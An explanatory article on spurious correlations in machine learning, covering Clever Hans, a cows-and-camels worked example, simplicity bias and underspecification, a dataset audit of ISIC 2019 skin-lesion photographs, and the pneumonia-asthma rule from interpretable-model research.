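# Safeguards against spurious correlations in deployed algorithms, and their limits

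## How a model comes to rely on an accidental cue, and what a safeguard can promise

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned a rule from examples with known answers and applies it to new cases. Sometimes the rule relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in the examples. The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to read and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, described in *Clever Hans*, that varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% when nobody present did. Wearing large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he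 could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

A spurious correlation is the counterpart in a trained model. It links a feature of the input, called the cue, to the label (the answer the model should give), and it holds in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use. For Hans, the cue was the head movement. For an image model, it may be the background of a photograph, the type of scanner or a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that such links often enter through the way people collect data, because some combinations of label and cue are far more common than others or a small sample contains a coincidence.

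### Several meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, and the two move together by chance or because something else causes both. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 65 papers and found four other reasons researchers object to a correlation. The feature may be irrelevant to the task, the correlation may not hold on new data, a person doing the same task might not use the feature, or using it may cause social harm.

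A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase drives both, so a statistician would call the link between them spurious, yet it is stable enough that brightness would give a fair forecast of the tide. A model that marks down women's job applications may be following a very stable pattern in past hiring and still do harm.

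For a deployed algorithm, the most pressing question is usually whether a correlation is stable, which depends on where the algorithm will be used. Grass is a good sign of a cow as long as all the photographs come from pastures. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold for, and no correlation holds under every possible change.

### A worked example: cows and camels

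A common illustration is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs and compares two rules. The background rule labels an animal "cow" if it is on grass and "camel" if it is on sand. The shape rule uses the animal's outline and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

| | Photographs | Background rule, correct | Shape rule, correct |
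|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Evenly mixed backgrounds | – | 50% | 90% |

Each of the first four rows is a group, the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the cue. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule. The background rule's overall accuracy equals the share of photographs with the usual background, so it is more accurate overall than the shape rule when that share is above 90% and less accurate when it is below. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Here, a shift to evenly mixed backgrounds lowers the background rule's accuracy to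 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) fits a model to minimise its average error on the training data. If P(g) is the share of group g in the data and L(g) the model's average loss (its penalty for errors) in that group, the two quantities at stake are

average loss = Σ P(g) · L(g)

worst-group loss = max L(g)

Ordinary training minimises only the average error. Cows on sand and camels on grass each account for 2.5% of that average, so misclassifying all of them adds only five percentage points to the error of a rule that relies on the background.

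Letting the model combine both features does not help in this example. If the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background, then when the two features disagree, the background favours its answer by odds of 19 to 1 and the shape favours the opposite answer by 9 to 1, so the background's answer is about twice as likely to be right. The background rule alone is therefore the most accurate rule available on these photographs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, in which the best score on the training distribution requires the cue, so better optimisation only makes reliance on it more certain.

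### Why ordinary training settles on the cue

Models come to rely on accidental cues even when shape gives the right answer every time, not only when a shape rule is wrong one time in ten and this reliance looks inevitable.

Models come to rely on accidental cues partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features first and sometimes to learn nothing else. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 and a car for one class and a 1 and a truck for the other. Either half was enough to get every label right, but the networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. On two artificial datasets, Shah and colleagues scrambled features and measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks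 a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the more complex features left it at 1.0, although these also predicted the label.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effect persisted with larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to provoke errors) and ensembles of several networks, all of which left the photograph unused. It also describes a spectral method that does find networks that use the photograph. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes in its review of these results that the bias can also do damage when the simple feature is the less predictive one.

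It is less clear why networks learn simple features first. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews studies which found that networks learn differences between class averages early, then how features vary together, and finer patterns later. The background colours, green and yellow, differ on average between the classes, so a network would learn them before the outline of a camel's hump. But the paper also allows that networks may favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent.

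A preference for simple features cannot fully explain why models rely on accidental cues. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, where the true feature is simple and always right while the cue is only partly reliable. The classifiers still used the cue, which the researchers traced to two causes.

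One cause is that few examples contradict the cue. With enough training, such a classifier approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples, or equivalently the smallest weights that put every example safely on its correct side. In the image data that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, those weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger set contains more awkward ones. Sorting all 1,000 animals by shape therefore takes large weights. It is cheaper to let the background sort the 950 usual photographs and to use shape for the 50 exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for everything. For a cue with values +1 and −1, the weight w on the cue satisfies

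1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

As exceptions become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound on w rises towards 1. When w is close to 1, a reversed background is enough to overturn a correct answer. When exceptions are common, r is close to 1 and the upper bound keeps w close to 0.

The other cause arises early in training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error. At the start all examples have roughly the same error, so the early steps push the weight on the cue in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which cue and label agree. That factor is 0.9 for the cows and camels and zero for evenly mixed backgrounds. As the errors shrink, so do the steps, and the excess weight fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million would roughly halve it. Nagarajan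 and colleagues isolated this effect in a balanced dataset by duplicating the images that agreed with the cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new shapes, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the cue.

More data helps up to a point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which favours the rule that needs the fewest bits in total to describe it and to correct its predictions across all the training examples. An accidental cue takes fewer bits to describe but leaves more to correct. If a shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the cue but saved half a bit per photograph, it would have the smaller total once there were more than 4,000 photographs. In experiments with coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched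 from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

In the same experiments, networks trained on still more data switched from the digit's shape to small watermarks, which predicted the label better within the training environments but required the network to memorise many patterns. A larger dataset may thus stop a network from relying on a simple cue but lead it to rely on a complicated one. The theory assumes that competing rules use entirely separate features, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are messier.

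The choice of training algorithm also affects whether a model relies on an accidental cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, on images of digits with an added pixel that indicates the label. Plain gradient descent relied on the digit and did better when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. Neither algorithm is a general remedy, because the better choice depends on whether the cue or the true feature dominates, which the developer often does not know.

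### Why an internal test does not reveal the cue

Developers normally test a model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If a developer sets aside 200 of the animal photographs at random, about 190 will show the usual background, so the background rule will again score about 95% and the shape rule about 90%. A developer who chooses the higher-scoring rule will therefore choose the one that relies on the background. Scoring each group of photographs separately would expose the problem, because the background rule misclassifies all of the roughly ten photographs with an unusual background. But this is possible only if someone already suspected the background and had recorded it.

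Even that would fail in other datasets. Suppose all 500 cows stand on grass, all 500 camels stand on sand, and the shape rule is now perfect. The shape rule and the background rule both give the right answer for every photograph, in training and in the internal test. If the cue always matches the label, no analysis of labels and scores can show which rule a model should use. That information has to come from outside the dataset, for example from a photograph of a cow on a beach or from someone who knows what makes an animal a cow.

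D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. The two outbreaks look the same at first, but in the standard model the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%.

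Neural networks show the same ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

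Medical and language models behaved similarly. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, by more than the smaller sample would explain. In another experiment, 100 versions of a language model identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The random seed therefore affected how much a model relied on gender as a cue.

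A structural failure tends to return each time the developer retrains the model, so testing one copy helps predict how the next will behave. When a failure comes from underspecification, those tests may not carry over, so a retrained model needs its own tests even if the data, the code and the headline score are unchanged.

### Which cues come to light first

Some spurious correlations involve a cue that is strong, visible to a person in the input, and easy to name. Each of these properties makes the correlation easier to detect.

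- A strong cue causes large errors in the exceptional groups, so a handful of exceptions is enough. Five cows on sand, all classified as camels, would make any tester suspicious. If a weaker cue lowered accuracy in that group only from 90% to 80%, a tester would need roughly 200 photographs in each of the groups compared to detect the gap reliably.
- A visible cue can catch the eye of someone who browses the data or inspects an explanation of the model's output.
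- A cue with a name gives testers something to act on. They can record it, sort results by it, remove it from an image or look for new data without it.

A network can rely on a cue that people cannot see. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a minority greenish, with no correlation between tint and animal. When all the test images were greenish, a network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the loss to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. This correlation is not visible to the eye, and checking whether cats were bluer than dogs would not have revealed it.

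Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate spuriousness only after a test set has exposed a failure, so the published record probably leans towards obvious cases. A long list of detected cues is good evidence that the problem is common, but it is little guide to how many subtler cues remain.

### What a safeguard can promise

Some safeguards offer a proven guarantee, some offer a statistical bound, and many offer only evidence without a bound.

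A proof's conclusion is certain wherever its assumptions hold, so the difficulty is usually in checking whether they do. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, on their easy tasks, a linear classifier trained on data free of both kinds of imbalance will not rely on the cue. Their assumptions include that the true feature always predicts the label and that the cue is independent of that feature within each class. Such conditions seldom hold for photographs and deep networks, where Nagarajan and colleagues expect many other failure modes.

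A tester can put a statistical bound on a model's failure rate without knowing how the model works. Suppose the tester draws 300 cases at random and the model gets all of them right. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This requires that the cases be drawn independently and at random from the population of interest, and that they were not already used to choose the model.

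The bound covers only the average failure rate on that one distribution. Suppose a model misclassifies every camel on grass, and such photographs make up one in a thousand at the tested source. A random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 74% of the time, and the tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 1%. In a region where half the camels stand on grass, the same model gets half the camels wrong. An external test, which uses data from a different source such as another hospital, can provide the same kind of bound for that source, but not for further sources.

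Most other checks provide evidence but no bound. D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests of this kind, which compare results across subgroups, change the test data in a chosen way, or alter a single input to see whether the output changes. A stress test can demonstrate a fault when the model fails it. If the model passes, a particular fault is less likely, but the result doesn't measure the risk from cues that nobody thought to test.

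A safeguard's value also depends on whether its test does what the tester believes. Before Pfungst obtained large blinders for the horse Hans, von Osten supplied smaller ones, which might have let Hans see around the edge. Pfungst marked 39 of 108 trials as undecided because he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. If he had counted these as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, as von Osten did, Hans would have been right in about half of the trials counted that way, and it would have seemed that he needed no visual signal.

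## Auditing the data before training: skin-lesion photographs

A developer can look for accidental cues before training any model by checking which features of a dataset are associated with the label. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing) to do this with medical data. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in the preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026.

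The main example is ISIC 2019, a public collection of photographs that doctors took through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. Developers use these photographs to train models that distinguish melanoma and other cancers from harmless moles. The photographs also differ in ways unrelated to the lesion, such as the clinic, the camera and whether someone laid a ruler beside the lesion to show its size, and a model could learn to use any of these differences as a cue.

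### Utility and detectability

G-AUDIT gives two scores to each attribute, meaning anything the dataset records about an example besides the input and the label. Utility is the amount that knowing the attribute A tells about the label Y:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. The difference is the mutual information, MI. In the earlier example of 1,000 cows and camels, the two animals are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty and gives the background a utility of 0.71. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

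High utility alone does not make an attribute dangerous. A model normally receives only the image, so it cannot use the year of a photograph unless the image contains some trace of the year. Detectability measures how well the attribute can be recovered in this way. The auditor trains a network to predict the attribute from the input, then compares its predictions, Â, with the recorded values:

detectability = MI(A; Â)

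The auditor divides the dataset into several parts, then holds out each part in turn and trains on the rest, so every image receives a prediction from a network that did not train on it. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a candidate cue.

One complication is that a network may guess the attribute from the diagnosis. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT, with an attribute that did not exist. They left a set of skin images unchanged and gave each one a made-up value that was correlated with the diagnosis. Networks predicted this value well above chance, simply because they could recognise cancers. Pavlak and colleagues therefore measured only the information that remains once the diagnosis is known:

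CMI(A; Â | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

For the made-up attribute, this conditional score was indistinguishable from zero, but it was still sensitive to real traces. When Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some images, the score stayed at 0.997 or higher until the noise became very faint, and it reached zero only when networks could no longer detect the noise.

G-AUDIT uses the same idea but trains separate predictors for benign and malignant images, so that no predictor can use the difference between them. It then calculates detectability from all the predictions together, which may reintroduce some information about the label. For instance, the predictor for malignant images could always predict the year in which cancers were most common. But if the images contained no trace of the attribute, this leak could not exceed the attribute's utility, so it matters little when utility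 is low and detectability is high.

Separating the data by label is right for skin images because a disease affects how the skin looks. It would be wrong where the input determines the label. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of wounds and disease, which are unrelated but can each cause death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, so looking only at deaths creates a link absent among patients in general. In such cases, the auditor trains one predictor on all the data. The auditor therefore needs to know, or assume, whether the label affects the input or the input affects the label.

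### The audit of ISIC 2019

ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 labelled photographs. Drenkow and colleagues reduced the diagnoses to benign and malignant, left out images with missing attribute values and resized the rest to 224 by 224 pixels. The audit gave these scores:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
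| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width score highest on both measures. Age helps predict the diagnosis but is hard to recover from a photograph. Skin colour is easier to recover but does not help predict the diagnosis in this dataset. An audit of patient characteristics alone would have missed the three strongest candidates.

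The number of pixels in a photograph helps to predict cancer in ISIC 2019, probably because the dataset was made by merging three collections. *Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train* (2021) reports that images are 600 by 450 pixels in HAM10000, 1024 by 1024 in BCN_20000 and of various sizes in the MSK collection. The original size is therefore a good clue to which collection a photograph came from.

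The collections also differ in the share of photographs that show cancer. From the counts in *DACB-Net* (2024), melanoma and basal cell carcinoma make up 16% of HAM10000 but 41% of the other photographs in ISIC 2019. With these shares, the formula for utility gives about 0.05 bits, which is how much knowing whether a photograph belongs to HAM10000 reduces uncertainty about these cancers. The audit's scale is slightly different, but this is close to the utility it found for height and width, so a photograph's source could account for most of the link between its dimensions and cancer.

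Image size can also help identify the instrument that took a photograph. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) report learning from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which runs the archive, that size is a good proxy for the instrument. They warn that this may not hold for other datasets and recommend recording the instrument itself.

Resizing the photographs did not remove the problem. The networks in the audit received only the small square copies but could still recover the original height and width. Some other difference between the sources, perhaps in colour, sharpness or framing, must have remained.

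### Estimating the possible damage

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, and Drenkow and colleagues caution that such scores are not easily comparable between datasets. They therefore offer an optional calibration, which estimates how much a cue of that strength could harm a model:

1. The auditor invents an attribute that matches the label exactly, and adds a visible mark to the images that have it.
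2. The auditor reverses the attribute for randomly chosen images, until its utility equals that of the real attribute.
3. The auditor trains a model to diagnose the marked images.
4. The auditor tests the model on images where the mark follows the same pattern as in training, and then on images where it always points to the wrong diagnosis. The fall in AUC between the two tests is the estimated worst-case loss.

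For year, height and width, this loss was about 0.2, which would lower an AUC of 0.9, for example, to 0.7. This is a large effect for such a weak cue. If a label is evenly split between two values, a two-valued attribute that matches it only about 63% of the time has a utility of 0.05.

Drenkow and colleagues call the estimate an approximate upper bound because it assumes that the cue is perfectly detectable and that its link with the label reverses completely. A real move to another clinic would often be less extreme. But the bound is unproven, since the estimate comes from one kind of mark and one kind of network, and a model that relied on several cues at once might lose more.

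There is some evidence that the two scores predict harm. Pavlak and colleagues added artificial flaws to HAM10000 images, in 36 combinations of flaw and strength of association with the diagnosis. Their test correctly classed 32 of these as visible. The four it missed all involved light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. When flaws had equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses.

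### From a suspect attribute to a faulty model

An audit produces a ranked list of hypotheses about a dataset. It does not show that any particular model relies on the top-ranked attributes. A model might be able to detect traces of the camera in a photograph and still base its diagnosis on the lesion.

Drenkow and colleagues also tested a network they had trained to recognise malignant lesions. They froze the network, replaced its final layer and trained only the new layer to predict each attribute. The new layer predicted the year almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 0.98 out of 1. The network's internal features therefore contained the year, but the original final layer may have ignored it, and finding out would take a stress test of the trained model.

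Someone with medical knowledge also has to judge whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw, since a genuine sign of disease should score high on both measures too. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location on the body out of their ranking of suspect attributes because all three are relevant to the diagnosis.

The same procedure works on other types of data. Drenkow and colleagues applied it to 5,201 passages from hospital notes, which annotators had checked for three kinds of stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on the specialty could still perform differently for different groups, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

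They also audited 34,386 intensive-care records, which developers can use to predict whether a patient will die. Some attributes could cause a worst-case loss of 0.2 AUC. Many of the most detectable attributes were markers for missing values, such as a temperature that nobody had entered. Hospitals differ in which tests they order, so a missing value can reveal something about the hospital as well as the patient. This suggests a weakness in the ISIC 2019 audit, which left out images with missing values and so would have missed any cue of this kind.

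Detectability scores for the intensive-care records varied with the type of model that made the predictions, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several types. A low score may mean only that the chosen model was too weak to detect a trace that another model could use.

### Rulers and other unrecorded attributes

This kind of audit can rank only attributes that someone recorded. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes earlier work in which classifiers trained on ISIC images often focused on rulers, hair and air pockets. But the G-AUDIT results for ISIC 2019 do not include rulers, so the audit provides no evidence about whether they pose a risk in that dataset.

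To test how rulers in photographs can mislead a model, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei took other ISIC images, removed the benign lesions photographed with rulers, and added extra copies of the malignant ones. A model trained on this skewed set had an AUC of 0.999 on photographs of 130 lesions without rulers. When they superimposed rulers on the same photographs, the AUC fell to 0.831. Because the skew was deliberate and strong, the experiment shows that rulers can mislead a model but does not measure how much models trained on ISIC 2019 rely on them.

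Pavlak and colleagues could include rulers in their audit of HAM10000 because they had additional labels from Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's project. They ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and surgical ink. HAM10000 also supplies 10,015 of the images in ISIC 2019, as *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) notes, so ruler labels existed for at least some of the photographs in the larger audit.

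Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) provide more complete labels in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*. In ISIC 2019, they found rulers in 3,445 images, ink marks in 621 and vignetting (dark corners or a dark circular border) in 9,187. They marked the ink and dark borders by hand, and used a neural network to find the rulers and hair, then corrected its output. They do not break the counts down by diagnosis, so the utility of a ruler in ISIC 2019 has yet to be calculated, though an auditor could now calculate it.

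The dark borders may deserve attention too. They appear in more than a third of the images and come partly from the dermatoscope's design, so they may also indicate which instrument was used. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* cites a study in which large dark corners made classifiers more likely to diagnose melanoma.

Even for recorded attributes, a low utility score applies only to the dataset in which it was measured. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in ISIC 2019, but Pavlak and colleagues ranked it second among their concerns in HAM10000. Zero utility also does not mean that a model will work equally well on all skin colours. If a dataset contains few photographs of dark skin, a model may perform poorly on dark skin even though skin colour does not help predict the diagnosis.

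Scoring attributes one at a time can also miss a cue that depends on two of them. Suppose one camera photographed mostly cancers in 2017 and mostly harmless moles in 2018, while a second camera did the reverse. Neither the camera nor the year would have any utility alone, but together they would predict the diagnosis well. An auditor could catch this by treating each combination of camera and year as a single attribute, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

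### Traces that people cannot see

Cameras also leave traces in photographs that, unlike rulers and ink, are often invisible. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. They covered 95% of each photograph, so that its subject was no longer recognisable, and tried to predict the camera's maker from the encoder's numbers. Random guessing among the nine makers would be right 11% of the time. Predictions from every encoder trained on images paired with text were right more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%.

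The follow-up study, *Invisible Shortcuts* by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), examines where these traces come from. In large collections of photographs, technical settings correlate with the subject. Football, for example, tends to be photographed at longer focal lengths than plots of land, so learning the signs of a long lens can help an encoder recognise football.

Stojnić and colleagues tested this explanation by recompressing the photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection, so that each category tended to have its own compression setting. As they strengthened this link, the networks became better at recognising compression, and also the camera's maker and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. At the strongest links, the networks became less accurate on the original test photographs. A cue in one technical setting can apparently make a network more sensitive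 to other technical traces.

Randomly altering colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale during training made networks much less sensitive to both compression and camera settings. For existing encoders, Stojnić and colleagues added a layer trained to hide the compression setting, which also weakened other technical traces. Neither method removed these traces entirely.

These studies used everyday photographs, so they do not measure the risk in skin images. But they show that a dataset can pass visual inspection and still contain a usable cue. Covering rulers or cropping photographs more tightly would not necessarily help, since the camera's maker was still partly predictable with 95% of the image covered.

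A statistical audit can find such a cue if the dataset includes the necessary information. Ramos and colleagues point out that most image datasets omit the camera details normally stored in a digital photograph's file. Compression settings are easier to recover, and Stojnić and colleagues measured them across ImageNet. People who assemble medical datasets could make later audits much more useful by keeping the original files and recording the clinic and instrument for every image.

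## Models that experts can read: pneumonia risk and asthma

An audit of a dataset identifies cues that a model could use. Developers can find out which cues a model does use by building it in a form that an expert can read before anyone relies on it. In a well-known project from the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable.

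### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, asthma, heart rate and blood test results. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

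The main measure was the death rate among patients a model predicted to survive. With every method, fewer than 1.5% of patients died in the group the model rated safest, which was about 30% of the total. The methods performed so similarly that confirming a difference between logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and any of the others would have required between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients.

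One method produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example that a patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, on one of the project's datasets, this method also produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than others, which is the opposite of what doctors would expect. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that it brought their risk below the average.

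This account came almost two decades after the original study. Cooper and colleagues list asthma among their 46 findings but do not mention the rule, and the 2015 paper does not compare death rates inside and outside intensive care. But Rich Caruana worked on both studies, and the 2015 model learned the same pattern from the 14,199 records. The pattern is therefore well supported. The explanation for it is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

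### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the 14,199 records their advantage was about 0.02. The researchers still considered them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They could have dealt with that rule, for example by leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they had no way to list what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

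As with the cows and camels, the internal test could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Adding more hospitals might not have helped either, since the records already came from 23 states. In slides for a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) imagines a model that was trained on a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95, and argues that it is unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

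### A model made of curves

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Their version also includes contributions from selected pairs of features. If p is the probability of death, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log odds of death, which the researchers call the risk score. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for any value of feature j, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for the values of features i and j together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

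The training procedure builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can bend or jump to fit the data. It repeats this on 100 random resamples of the data, averages the results, and uses the variation between them to compute error bars. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter in combination. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of 46 single-feature graphs and 10 two-feature maps.

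Caruana and colleagues compared the model's AUC with those of other models for predicting pneumonia risk and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
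| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The table omits neural networks, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes the new pneumonia model as equal to the best networks from the 1990s. Making the model readable apparently did not reduce its accuracy on these data.

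### Reading and editing the asthma term

A doctor reads each graph by its height. Values above zero raise the patient's predicted risk and values below zero lower it. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Asthma is either present or absent, so its graph has only two levels, and the lower one is for patients with asthma.

The doctor edits the model by deleting or redrawing this graph. Suppose that asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure), and consider an 86-year-old with asthma whose age contributes 0.35 and whose other findings contribute nothing. With a constant of −2.2, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 − 0.3 = −2.15, or a 10.4% risk of death. Deleting the asthma term raises this risk to 13.6%, and redrawing it at +0.3 raises it to 17.5%. Caruana and colleagues centre every graph so that its average over the training patients is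 zero, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions for patients in general.

Experts who redraw the asthma graph must use medical knowledge to set its level, because the records include no asthma patients who were treated at home. The internal test cannot show whether the edit is correct, and the edit would probably lower the model's score, because asthma patients in the test data did die less often.

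In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph showed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. 91% of patients had a zero.

### A correct prediction that misleads

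The asthma rule is a correct prediction of who died under the care that hospitals then gave. A hospital could use it to forecast next month's deaths, provided that its doctors went on treating asthma patients in the same way. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs a different probability:

- the model estimates P(death | findings, usual hospital care)
- the decision depends on P(death | findings, treatment at home)

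Cooper and colleagues recognised this gap. They wrote that using their models to choose where to treat patients meant assuming that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues stated much the same assumption. It may hold for a healthy 20-year-old, but it fails for patients whose risk is low only because of the treatment they receive in hospital. The asthma rule identified one such group, for whom relying on the assumption could be fatal.

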